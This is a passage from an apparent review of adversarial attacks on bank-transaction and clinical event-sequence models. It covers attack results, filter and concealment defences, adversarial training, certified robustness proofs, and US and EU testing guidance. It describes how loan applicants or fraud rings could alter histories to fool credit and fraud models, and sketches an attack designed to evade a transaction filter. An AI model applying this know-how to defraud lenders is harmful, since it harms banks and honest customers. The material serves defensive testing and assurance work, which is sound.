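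Only one of the seven attacks was planned on the averaged network. It used gradients and lowered the network's ROC AUC to 0.6976. The same altered histories did more harm to the plain GRU, lowering its ROC AUC to 0.6607, so the attack may have been poor at exploiting its intended target. Random sampling can make gradients noisy, and an attacker has to average over many samples to get a reliable one. A greedy search doesn't have this problem, but the table includes no greedy attack planned on the averaged network. Planning one would take about 90,000 runs of the GRU per customer, which is slow but feasible.

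### Whether boosted trees are more robust

Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that gradient boosting resists attacks better than neural networks. Their single boosted model uses about 400 aggregates of the transaction history, mostly the sum and mean of amounts for each merchant code. Because labelled data were scarce, they trained it by distillation, teaching it to reproduce the averaged network's scores. On clean histories it beat the plain GRU by 0.038.

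When each model faced an attack planned on it, the boosted model fell by 0.36 to 0.3783 and the GRU fell by 0.31 to 0.3958. On the customer-loss data, five changes brought both models to about 0.34, from 0.823 for the boosted model and 0.767 for the GRU.

Attacks planned on the other type of model support the same conclusion. The GRU lost an average of 0.013 under the two searches planned only on boosted models, while the single boosted model lost 0.021 under the three attacks planned only on networks. The single boosted model's higher mean in the table therefore comes from a better score before any attack and from which attacks were included. Four of the seven were planned at least partly on the plain GRU, and two at least partly on the single boosted model.

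One advantage of trees is that an attacker can't use gradients on them directly. The gradient attack was the most damaging of the seven against the GRU, reducing its ROC AUC to 0.3343. But the boosted model's result under greedy search shows that an attacker who has the model doesn't need gradients.

### Features the attacker cannot touch

One of the winning team's entries was an ensemble in which three of the five boosted models used only features that attackers could not change under the competition's rules. Together, these three models held three quarters of the weight. Their features were presumably based on times and currencies, since the attackers changed codes and amounts. A real loan applicant may be able to change some of these features, because customers can choose when to shop.

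The attack cannot affect a model that uses nothing else, but such a model is less accurate. Its ROC AUC was 0.6883 on one half of the test data and 0.6309 on the other, compared with 0.7415 and 0.7279 for the single boosted model. The mixed ensemble avoids most of this loss, scoring 0.7519 on the first half and 0.7221 on the second with clean histories.

Even so, an attack planned on one ordinary model, with an eighth of the weight, lowered the ensemble's performance to 0.5347. An invented example shows how this might happen. When few customers default, most scores are close to zero. Suppose all five models give a reliable customer 0.03 and a defaulter 0.06. If an attack raises the reliable customer's score to 0.30 in the two ordinary models, which hold a quarter of the weight, the average becomes 0.0975 and the reliable customer looks riskier than the defaulter. Lowering the defaulter's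 score to zero in those two models has much less effect, because the defaulter's average falls only to 0.045, which is still above 0.03.

If the ensemble averages probabilities in this way, much of its loss comes from customers the attack made look worse, so it may protect a lender better than the table suggests. Separate results for customers made to look better and customers made to look worse would show whether it does.

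Sokerin and colleagues add a summary of other customers' behaviour, which is largely outside an applicant's control, to a model of transaction histories. They report that this improved performance when the Concat FGSM attack had appended transactions to the histories. It is less clear whether the improvement would hold against an attack designed around the added summary.

### Filtering out suspicious transactions

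The best defence in the table tries to remove the attacker's transactions before scoring the customer. A separate boosted classifier processes each transaction individually and estimates whether an attacker planted it. The system drops the suspicious ones and passes the rest to the boosted models. The defence's mean ROC AUC under attack was 0.7406, compared with 0.5548 for the plain GRU, and none of the seven attacks brought its AUC below 0.7148.

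The defence lowered scores on clean data in some tests, although Zaytsev and colleagues write that it doesn't reduce accuracy. On the first half of the default data, the filtered system scored 0.7529 and the single boosted model 0.7415. On the second half, the filtered system was slightly worse, at 0.7197 against 0.7279. On the customer-loss data it scored 0.799 against 0.823, but the ensemble without a filter scored 0.800, so most of that drop seems to come from the ensemble and very little from the filter.

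The results under attack are less reliable. The filter was trained on a subset of the attacks, so its training data probably included transactions much like those it was later tested on, as in Fursov and colleagues' tests of their detectors. More importantly, none of the seven attacks was designed to evade the filter. The attackers chose whatever did the most damage to an unfiltered model and had no reason to avoid looking suspicious.

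*An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) describes a similar defence for malware detection. Its detector processes a program's actions in sequence, focuses on the critical ones and filters out harmless-looking fragments that an attacker has inserted. It outperformed the other detectors in the comparison, but the inserted fragments came from a generator trained on normal programs, which is easier to defend against than one trained to get past the filter.

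Filters pose another risk in lending. Customers who learn what makes a transaction look planted may be able to make an incriminating payment look that way, so that the bank's system removes it from their history. Testing a filter only against attacks that insert harmless transactions would not reveal this risk.

### Keeping the model secret

Zaytsev and colleagues write that the "most effective defense is model concealment", and the contrast between a loss of 0.45 and one of 0.05 seems to support them. But the 0.05 comes from a tournament in which attackers had only two rounds and no access to the targets, so their attacks had to work at the first attempt.

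Keeping a model secret also protects a bank only as long as no attacker has a similar one. When the attacker's substitute model was close to the target, ten changes lowered the ROC AUC by as much as 0.4. When it had a different architecture, the attack did little more damage than random changes. In the table, a search planned on the single boosted model alone lowered the score of the two-model ensemble that includes it from 0.7432 to 0.4250.

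Many banks use boosted trees on aggregated payments, so an outsider may well guess the architecture correctly on the first try. The substitute model doesn't need to be accurate. The winning attacker used an ensemble of 100 boosted models, each considerably worse than the GRU, and Zaytsev and colleagues found that the models' quality didn't affect the quality of the attack. Attackers do need suitable training data, and the competition gave them labelled data on 7,080 customers of the same bank, which a fraud ring would find hard to obtain.

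A leaked model is a more urgent problem, since the participants broke the GRU completely within two weeks. Replacing the leaked model with a retrained one of the same design might not help much, because attacks transfer between similar models. A bank would do better to have a replacement ready that uses a different architecture and different features.

### Adversarial training for codes

Zaytsev and colleagues also tried three published forms of adversarial training and indicate that, unlike the filter, these reduced accuracy on clean data. Producing attacks during training also takes a lot of computation. A standard search first tries every code at every position, which means 300,000 runs of the model for a single customer with 300 transactions and 1,000 possible codes. The trainer has to repeat this search whenever the model changes.

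Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, replace the search with a table of probabilities. For each position i in the sequence, the table π holds the chance that the attacked sequence will have each possible code there. The attack adjusts the table by gradient ascent to maximise

E[L(f(x′), y)] − λ[Σ CE(xᵢ, πᵢ) − ζ]⁺.

The first term is the model's average loss on sequences x′ drawn from the table. CE(xᵢ, πᵢ) is the negative logarithm of the chance that position i keeps its original code, so it is 0.11 if that chance is 90% and 0.69 if it is 50%. A penalty with weight λ applies only when the sum of CE(xᵢ, πᵢ) over all positions exceeds the allowance ζ. Xu and colleagues use Gumbel-Softmax, as DILMA does, to get a gradient through the random draw. The number of model runs doesn't grow with the number of codes or the edit budget,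 so it is practical to attack whole batches of sequences during training.

The attack works on event-like data. On security logs with 20 entries and 1,103 possible codes, five changes fooled an LSTM 96.6% of the time, compared with 91.2% for a greedy search. The defence was tested only on text, where it had a noticeable cost:

| Data and model | Clean error, before → after | Error under this attack, before → after |
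|---|---|---|
| News articles, convolutional network | 8.7% → 14.6% | 80.8% → 49.5% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 15.5% → 18.6% | 92.3% → 33.9% |

On the news articles, HotFlip caused about as many errors as the new attack before training (79.7%) and somewhat fewer after training (45.4%). This suggests that the trained model didn't just learn to recognise one attack.

Raff and colleagues' method of comparing errors helps in judging whether the trade-off is worthwhile. If all errors are equally serious, the trained news classifier makes fewer errors only when more than 16% of its inputs are attacks. For the film reviews, the threshold is 5%. If one loan application in 1,000 were an attack and the news figures applied, an error caused by an attack would have to be about 190 times as serious as an ordinary one. The trade-off could be quite different for transactions, and it would be useful to know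 what it is.

Xu and colleagues left the security logs out of their defence tests, saying there were too few samples (no more than 1,000), but elsewhere they give the size of the dataset as 242,467. The omission is unfortunate because the logs were the data in the study most like a bank's event sequences.

### When the attacker has the defended model

*Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes* (Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test, using transformers that predict the type and time of the next event in a sequence. Its attack, PERMTPP, learns to reorder the events and then shifts their times to fit the new order. On event sequences from the shopping site Taobao, an ordinary model predicted the next event's type correctly 43.7% of the time.

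Three forms of adversarial training raised accuracy on clean data to between 46% and 47%. The trained models were much less robust, however, than tests with PGD, a gradient method from image research, had suggested. PGD cut the ordinary model's accuracy to 18.4%, while a model trained against PGD kept 42.0% under the same attack. PERMTPP reduced that model's accuracy to 18.6%, and that of the other two trained models to 19.9% and 21.1%. All three still did better than the ordinary model, which fell to 9.2% under PERMTPP.

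Keeping the model secret also made a large difference here. When the attacker had to plan PERMTPP on another copy, trained on the same data from a different random start, the PGD-trained model kept 41.5% accuracy. On a second dataset, Health, adversarial training against PGD did not help even when the attacker could plan PERMTPP directly on the target model. The PGD-trained model's accuracy was 40.8%, slightly below the ordinary model's 42.6%.

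Bank customers couldn't carry out this attack because they can't reorder past payments, and the experiment tested next-event prediction, which is a different task from scoring a customer. It is still good evidence that a model's resistance to the attack used in training can be a very poor guide to its resistance to a different attack.

*ROBAD* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2025) studIed a more feasible change, in which a dishonest user of a website adds one post to their history. Earlier research had found that even appending a copy of an old post lowered a detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 12.67%. ROBAD trains a model on histories with simulated attacks and rewards it for giving the original and attacked histories similar summary vectors. Of the detectors compared, it had the highest F1 without an attack and the smallest drop under attack. A bank that copied this method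 would teach its model to discount a customer's newest purchases, some of which may be real signs of financial trouble.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) tested a money-laundering detector against a launderer who knows its parameters and can redirect illicit payments, but only to other criminal accounts. Redirecting half of these payments lowered PR-AUC by up to a fifth. Redirecting 5% or fewer lowered it by less than 5%.

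A detector trained against attacks that redirected 20% of the illicit payments lost only about as much performance under attack as the ordinary detector lost when payments were redirected at random. This training changed PR-AUC on clean data by at most 1.3 percentage points. However, the payments are synthetic, and the detector's input is a network of accounts instead of one customer's history. Heijmans and colleagues also used the same attack algorithm for training and testing, a weakness that PERMTPP exposed in the Taobao models.

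### Choosing an attack for the test

A bank can't correct this weakness just by running more attacks from a standard toolkit. *TabAttackBench* (2025) found that all the attacks it tested on tabular data, except PGD, mostly changed numbers rather than categories. A model could withstand nearly all of them and still be easy to fool with a different merchant code. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) combines the gradient method CAPGD, which Zeng and colleagues used in FraudBench, with a slower evolutionary search. It proposes this combination as the minimum test for any defence of a tabular model. "Adaptive" in its title refers to combining the two methods, so an attack that is adaptive in this sense may not take account of a particular defence.

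An attack that accounts for the transaction filter would need only a small change to the existing search. At each step, the attacker would run the filter on the 1,000 candidate transactions, discard those it would remove, and score the rest on the complete system. If the filter rejected 95% of them, 50 would remain at each step, or 500 over the ten steps. These might be too ordinary to have much effect, which would justify the filter's place at the top of the table. There is some reason to doubt this, because Zaytsev and colleagues report that more plausible substitutions led to stronger attacks, even when the substitute differed considerably from the target.

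The test should also record how many honest transactions the filter removes, and separately count the defaulters reclassified as acceptable and the reliable customers reclassified as unacceptable. It should let the attacker append purchases but not replace old ones, to match what a loan applicant can do. The competition's dataset, the GRU and its weights are public, so another team could run this test without a bank's cooperation once it had rebuilt the filter.

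## What can be proved about resistance to edits

Testing can show that a model is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is safe, because another technique may find an altered input that the first one missed (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019, *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*). According to Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, stronger attacks defeated six of the nine defences due to appear at a 2018 machine-learning conference, months before it took place.

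A certificate proves that no attack within a given edit budget can change the classifier's prediction, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For a budget of one edit, a bank could get a certificate by trying every possible change. Larger budgets allow far too many combinations to try, so a certificate requires a mathematical shortcut.

### Voting on thinned histories

Randomized smoothing runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority answer. For images, the alteration is usually a little noise added to every pixel. A merchant or diagnosis code can't change slightly, so the RS-Del method instead deletes each event independently with probability p, runs the model on what remains, and repeats.

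Let μ be the chance that the model gives its majority answer on a randomly thinned copy of a customer's history. Suppose the customer then appends k purchases. All k disappear from a share p^k of the thinned copies. Because the deletions are independent, those copies are ordinary random thinnings of the old history, and the model gives the original answer for a share μ of them. Even if the model gives the opposite answer whenever a new purchase is visible, the original answer keeps at least

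p^k · μ

of the votes. If this is more than half, the decision stays the same.

Replacing k old events can do more damage, because the attacker removes evidence as well as adding it. In a share p^k of the copies, all k of these events are missing, and the attack makes no difference. In the remaining 1 − p^k, every vote for the original answer could switch. The original answer therefore keeps at least

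μ − (1 − p^k).

This proof makes no assumptions about the model, unlike the greedy-search guarantees described earlier, which require a smooth model. It applies to a GRU, a transformer or a model with a hidden backdoor, as long as the attacker's events fit the budget. It also covers purchases inserted anywhere in the history, so it holds even if the model gives more weight to recent events.

The bank must delete events before it calculates anything from them. If it totals the last 30 days' withdrawals before deleting events, the attacker's withdrawal stays in the total and the proof fails. The same problem arises if, before the deletion, a model like PRAGMA calculates each event's time relative to the latest event.

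### How large the majority must be

With p = 0.95, the model sees an average of only 15 events from a history of 300. The table gives the share of votes that the original answer must exceed before the attack to be certain of keeping its majority afterward. The last column covers an attacker who removes events and uses a similar bound from RS-Del, 1 − (1 − μ)/p^k.

| Events changed | Appended | Replaced | Removed |
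|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.526 | 0.550 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.646 | 0.726 | 0.613 |
| 10 | 0.835 | 0.901 | 0.701 |
| 13 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.743 |

Even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee that the prediction will withstand 14 appended or replaced events. The bank could delete more events to cover more changes, but the model would then have fewer than 15 payments to base its prediction on.

The "removed" column is the most useful for a lender, because the bank sees only the history that the applicant has already altered. If more than 70.1% of the votes on that history are for approval, removing any ten events would still leave a majority for approval. An applicant who had made ten purchases to impress the model would therefore have got the loan without them. A bank could automatically approve applicants above that share and review the rest by hand.

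Short histories are harder to protect. Covering two replacements in the invented patient's seven diagnosis codes requires p above 0.707, so the model would receive about two codes on average, and none about 9% of the time.

The bank can only estimate μ, because a history of 300 events has 2³⁰⁰ possible thinned copies. It samples some of the copies and uses a 95% lower confidence limit on μ instead of the observed share. If 850 of 1,000 copies give the original answer, the limit is about 0.83, just too low to certify ten appended purchases. If 8,500 of 10,000 do, the limit is about 0.844, which is high enough. The larger sample takes 10,000 runs of the model, though each run covers only about 15 events. There is up to a 5% chance that the sample is misleading and the certificate is invalid.

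### Why averaging over 90% samples has no such proof

In the subsampling defence, Zaytsev and colleagues kept 90% of each customer's transactions, so the probability p of dropping any one transaction was about 0.1. An appended purchase is therefore missing from only a tenth of the samples, and the bound guarantees the original answer no more than 10% of the votes. Guaranteeing a majority against even one added purchase would require p to be at least 0.5.

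This is consistent with the defence's good results in the tests described earlier, because the proof has to allow for the worst possible model, such as one that approves anyone with a certain rare code in their history. A particular GRU may be much harder to fool, but the proof uses no information about it.

### Certificates for images and malware

Lee and colleagues were among the first to prove such guarantees for discrete inputs. Their method keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random one. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) instead keeps a fixed number of pixels and marks the others as missing. This gives the model more information, because the input shows which pixels are real. The paper's bound is nearly the same as the one for replaced events above. If the model received exactly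 15 of 300 payments, a guarantee against ten replacements would require a vote share above 0.906 instead of 0.901.

Certified accuracy is the share of test cases for which the model's answer is both correct and provably unchanged within the budget.

| Study | Data | Changes covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Black-and-white handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1 pixel | 92.1% |
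| Lee and colleagues | The same | 2 pixels | 77.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | Photographs (ImageNet) | 1 colour value of 1 pixel | 53.8% |
| Levine and Feizi | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8 pixels | at least 50% |
| Levine and Feizi | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 7 pixels | at least 50% |
| Levine and Feizi | Photographs (ImageNet) | 16 pixels | at least 50% |
| Huang and colleagues | Windows programs, harmless or malicious | 128 bytes inserted, deleted or replaced | 91% |

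These guarantees can be far too cautious. For the digits, Lee and colleagues also tried every change of one or two pixels, and found that the true figures were 95.4% for one pixel and 92.6% for two. The certified figure was close to the true one for one pixel, but for two it left out many robust predictions. On Levine and Feizi's digits, the median certificate covered eight pixels, while the attack they tested needed a median of 31. The smallest successful attack probably lies between the two.

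Smoothing reduced ordinary accuracy by widely varying amounts. Levine and Feizi's classifier for small photographs was right 78% of the time, compared with 93% for the same network without smoothing. For malware, RS-Del deleted 99.5% of the bytes, and accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 96.5%.

The malware results are the closest to event sequences, because a program is a long list of symbols and attackers can insert new ones. With 199 of every 200 bytes deleted, the formula can certify at most 138 changes, and the median program had a certificate for 137. The votes for most programs must therefore have been nearly unanimous. Models that predict loan default are much less accurate than malware detectors, and refused applicants are unlikely to get such one-sided votes. A program is also much longer than a payment history. The 137 bytes were about 0.06% of the median file, while ten changes are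 about 3% of a history of 300 payments.

Smoothing may also help against attacks too large for the certificate to cover. Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks, four of which made far more changes than the certificate covers. In four of the six tests, the attack succeeded less often against the smoothed detector than against the unprotected one.

A more recent method, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the input. It deletes a larger share of long texts, which can usually lose more words and remain understandable. In four text-classification tasks, this raised the average number of edits a certificate covers by more than 50% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The median number of altered texts covered by a certificate rose by a factor of up to 10³⁰. This increase is less dramatic than it seems, because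 the number of possible texts grows so quickly with each edit. In a history of 300 payments with 1,000 codes, six replacements are enough to produce about 10³⁰ different histories. The method could suit banks, whose customers have histories of very different lengths, but results on text can't show how well it would work for a model that predicts loan defaults.

### Checking boosted trees exactly

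For boosted trees, a program can sometimes prove robustness without random deletion. Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a set of ranges, such as withdrawals below 300 and at least two grocery purchases. To check a single tree, the program looks for the nearest leaf that gives a different answer, which takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

Checking many trees together is harder because their leaves can conflict. Suppose one tree adds 0.4 to a customer's score when withdrawals are below 300, and another adds 0.3 when they are above 500. Adding the worst leaf from each tree gives an attacker an apparent gain of 0.7, but no customer can reach both leaves. Finding the worst combination that can occur is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An earlier exact method used integer programming, which can take minutes per prediction on large models.

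Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, combine a few trees at a time, discard impossible combinations of leaves, and add up the worst remaining result from each group. The sum is a safe bound on the model's worst-case output, and it becomes exact if all the trees are combined. They proved that a 200-tree model, trained to resist attacks, classified 78% of test images of handwritten digits correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for an exact method.

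Results on a small diabetes dataset show how an attack can make a model look safer than it is. On average, the attack had to change fields by up to 0.064 of their range to reverse a prediction. The exact method showed that 0.049 was enough, and the faster method guaranteed that changes smaller than 0.042 would not reverse it.

Other research has improved the checking programs or made the trees easier to check. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) tests one such program on insurance, housing, forest and physics data. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) changes how the trees are trained so that a program can check them efficiently.

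These methods limit how far each number can move, while a budget for transactions limits how many events the attacker can add. A bank could convert such a budget into limits on each number, because Chen and colleagues' method accepts a separate range for every feature. If the attacker can add ten purchases, the count for any merchant code can rise by zero to ten, and the bank can freeze features that the applicant can't change. The resulting certificate would be valid but probably very cautious, because if there were 400 codes, the ranges would include a customer whose counts had all risen by ten, which would take 4,000 purchases.

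### Payments and patient records

A limited search for work from 2025 onwards found no certificate tested on bank-transaction or clinical sequences, though one may exist. The current evidence comes from other kinds of data.

The closest result found was for census records. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers changes to numbers and categories together, which a payment's amount and merchant code would require. It tested a linear classifier on the Adult dataset of census income data. Certified accuracy was still above 30% at a combined numerical change of 1.9 when no categories changed, but the method certified nothing beyond a numerical change of 0.75 when two categories changed. Each record is a single row, so this experiment doesn't cover inserted events.

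For laboratory values and vital signs, the usual method adds normally distributed noise. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, gives the certified distance as

r = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, a is a lower limit on the leading answer's vote share, b is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, r is 0.32. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attack on intensive-care records described earlier changed about 27 entries by up to 0.15 each, a distance of up to 0.78, so this certificate would not cover the largest such attacks.

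*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared certified accuracy with robustness measured under real attacks. Measured robustness was higher in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. This only weakly supports the certificates, because measured robustness excludes records that the model got wrong before the attack, while certified accuracy counts them as failures. The attacks were also planned on a different model, so they may have been weak.

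### A certified answer can be wrong

A certificate guarantees only that an answer won't change, so even a useless model can have one. A model that predicts repayment for every customer never changes its answer. On a dataset with 4% defaults, its certified accuracy would be 96% for any edit budget. A lender therefore needs to know what share of defaulters the model correctly refuses with a certificate.

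Wrong labels can also inflate certified accuracy. If the test data list an undetected fraud as an honest payment, a model that always accepts it is counted as correct and robust. A certificate does not show that the record itself is true. If a biller entered a false diagnosis, the model may give a provably stable answer based on it.

The attacker may also exceed the edit budget. A certificate that covers ten purchases gives no guarantee if an applicant makes 14, and small purchases cost little.

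A larger certified budget can make a clinical model worse, because some edits should change the prediction. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word but have opposite meanings. A sentiment classifier certified against any one-word change would get at least one of them wrong. Similarly, a kidney-injury model certified against one added diagnosis would keep a low-risk patient in the low-risk group even after a heart attack was diagnosed.

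For lending and fraud, the bank can limit this problem by protecting only the decisions that an attacker wants to reverse. RS-Del lets its user set different voting thresholds for different answers. In malware detection, this raised the median certificate for malicious programs to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. A bank could similarly make the model's refusals hard to reverse while still letting it change an approval when the customer starts missing payments.

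The bank could also delete only the events that are easy to fake. If applicants can add drug-store purchases but not salary payments from a verified employer, the bank can keep every salary payment and randomly delete events from the rest. The proof still holds, because all k fake purchases disappear with probability p^k. The model would then receive the customer's full income history and one in 20 of their purchases. A bank could use its existing data to test whether that is enough to predict default.

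## Testing, monitoring and legal duties in banks and hospitals

An American bank can deploy a credit or fraud model without testing it against attacks. The main federal guidance on bank models, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), doesn't mention adversarial testing and isn't enforceable. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require credit-scoring models to be protected against adversarial examples, but it exempts fraud detectors. The duties for clinical models depend largely on whether the software counts as a medical device.

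A bank or hospital that wants to test its model anyway can keep an assurance file, a set of documents that lets someone who didn't build the model judge how well it would withstand an attack. None of the frameworks below defines such a file for event sequences, so the institution has to assemble one from research proposals and general security advice.

### Voluntary frameworks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also known as AI 100-2, is a report from NIST, the US standards agency. It classifies attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The report is voluntary guidance and sets no legal standard.

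In these terms, a loan applicant who makes two drug-store purchases to lower his default score carries out an evasion attack on the model's integrity. He controls some of the model's input but knows almost nothing about how it works. A fraud ring that knows how the bank calculates the model's features, but doesn't know its parameters, has what the report calls gray-box knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues consider this case important in finance and health care, where institutions often calculate features before training a model.

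The classification is too coarse to describe an attacker fully. It has one category for control over the model's input, so it doesn't distinguish a customer who can only add payments from an intruder who can rewrite old ones. Its list of data types covers images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tables, but not event sequences.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is also voluntary and much more general. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", organisations evaluate and document the security and resilience of their systems, but they choose the tests themselves.

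MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques and case studies. Vassilev and colleagues cite one ATLAS case in which researchers trained their own copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned to attack the real one. A lender could follow the same steps with a substitute default model.

NIST is also turning its classification into a list of security measures. A draft outline (NIST, 2026) selects measures for predictive AI, including threat modelling, penetration testing, input checks and fail-safe procedures, from the agency's general security catalogue. Its two worked examples are predicting machine failures and screening job applicants. Job screening resembles lending because outsiders supply much of the data and want a particular outcome.

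NIST planned to publish a full draft for comment by the end of June 2026, but the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only the January outline when NIST updated it in October. The project has a new name because a September executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### What an assurance file would contain

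The table lists eight items in the order a tester would need them. The last column applies only to systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk.

| Item | Who proposes it | US bank guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written threat model | NIST, in its draft | Not mentioned | General duty to manage risks |
| Valid edits that the attacker controls | Zeng and colleagues | Not mentioned | Not specified |
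| Attacks that know the defence | Vassilev and colleagues | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Results on rare positives | Zeng and colleagues | Comparison with real outcomes | Accuracy figures, with no set measure |
| Limits on queries and score disclosure | NIST, in part | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Monitoring for unusual sequences | NIST, in general terms | Monitoring of performance | Monitoring after release |
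| Human review near the threshold | None of these sources | Not mentioned | Human oversight, with no set range |
| Fallback | NIST, in its draft | Not mentioned | Suggested as an option |

Neither the US guidance nor the AI Act specifically requires testing with valid edits, testing with attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, query limits, or review of cases near the threshold. The other items have at most a general legal basis.

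A **threat model** is a document that states who might attack, what they can change, what they would gain and what they learn from the model's answers. A lender's version might describe an applicant who can add ten purchases costing up to €500 in total, applies twice a year and learns only whether the bank approved the loan. The document should also list every decision that depends on the same network. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies ask banks to consider risks that arise when several models share data or methods. If a bank uses one pre-trained transformer for both lending and fraud detection, someone who steals a copy can plan attacks on both.

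**Valid edits.** A tester needs rules for which records are possible and a separate list of what the attacker can change. General attack software rarely supplies either. For payments, the rules must require every total to be recalculated after each added payment. For diagnosis codes, the tester should also record whether a doctor who saw only the altered chart would have changed the estimate. Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting both the loss of predictive quality and the number of valid attacks, because their benchmark showed that either measure can be misleading on its own.

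Vassilev and colleagues describe many defences that failed against attacks designed to defeat them. One pair of researchers got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another group defeated 13 published defences. Vassilev and colleagues therefore ask those who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. A second team should try too, because people who have built a defence have little incentive to find its faults. The nearest equivalent in the US bank guidance is "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed. The agencies do not ask these experts to carry out attacks, but a bank could.

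**Rare positives.** A test needs enough frauds or defaults to give a reliable answer. A bank needs up to about 385 frauds to estimate what share of them an attack gets past its detector, to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. Finding that many takes about 226,000 payments if 0.17% are fraudulent, and nearly four million if the rate is one in 10,000. A lender with a 4% default rate needs only about 9,600 customers to find 385 defaulters. The file should count the bad cases that the attack got accepted separately from the good ones that it got refused.

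A cap on queries has to be low to be useful. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and MedAttacker may need only about 155 scores to alter one patient's record. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would therefore stop very few of these attacks, especially if the attacker has several accounts.

Hiding the exact score can help more. In the additive model described earlier, a customer has a default risk of 0.65 and the bank refuses anyone above 0.5. If the most helpful single purchase has a weight of −0.4, it lowers the risk only to 0.55. An attacker who sees scores can rank 400 merchant codes by trying each once, but an attacker who sees only decisions gets 400 refusals and learns nothing about which code is best. However, some attacks need only decisions, because they start from a record that the model accepts and gradually make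 it more like the attacker's own.

Regulation B requires American lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the decision or tell them how to obtain those reasons. The reasons give an attacker some idea of which features matter, so the threat model should assume the attacker has this information. In its draft, NIST asks organisations to limit access to the model itself to the people and systems that need it.

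**Monitoring.** Checking a model's predictions against later events probably won't reveal a small attack. If a bank grants 100,000 loans with a default rate of 4%, it expects about 4,000 defaults, and chance typically moves that number by about 60. Fifty defaults by applicants who cheated the model would fall within that normal variation. Monitoring fraud detection is harder still, because a bank may record a fraud it missed as an honest payment.

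The bank can look for unusual sequences instead, such as several purchases in categories that are new to the customer shortly before a loan application. It could also recalculate each score without the latest ten purchases and investigate large differences. Most flagged customers will be honest, as with the detectors of attacked histories described earlier. Staff could fully check a small random sample of approved cases to estimate what both the model and the monitoring miss.

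**Human review.** Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing websites that sends uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers examined 4,600 of these cases and identified 100 as adversarial examples. Attacks can therefore end up near the detector's threshold, where a person may catch them. The count of 100 excludes any websites that fooled the detector completely, because those never reached an analyst.

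A narrow review range is easy to evade. Suppose a bank refuses applicants who score above 0.25 and has staff review those between 0.20 and 0.25. The invented bank customer's two purchases lowered his score from 0.31 to 0.22, so staff would review his application. A third purchase with the same effect would lower the score to about 0.18 and avoid the review. To catch an applicant who started just above 0.25 and made ten such purchases, staff would have to review every score down to about 0.03, which could include a large share of the approved applicants. The bank could reduce this work by reviewing only the applicants in that range whose scores depend heavily on recent purchases.

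The last document is a fallback plan in case the model leaks or an attack succeeds. NIST's draft lists fail-safe procedures among its possible measures. A bank could switch to the differently designed replacement model suggested earlier. A hospital might return to a simple risk score that staff can calculate from a few measurements.

The replacement should go through the same tests in advance, so that a bank doesn't have to replace a leaked credit model with an unvalidated one. The US bank guidance allows for cases where a bank urgently needs a model it has not yet validated, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

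### American bank guidance

For 15 years, American banks managed the risks of their models under guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The agencies describe testing mainly as a check on ordinary performance. Developers test the model on customers and periods that were not in the training data, compare it with alternatives and examine the quality of the inputs. Later, the bank compares predictions with real outcomes and watches for changes in its products, clients or markets. A recurrent network could pass all these checks even if two more purchases would reverse its prediction.

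A bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for not following the guidance, but regulators can act if poor control of model risk leads to an unsafe or unsound practice or a violation of law. A bank that lost a large sum through a weakness it knew about could therefore face regulatory action, even though nobody had told it to test for that weakness.

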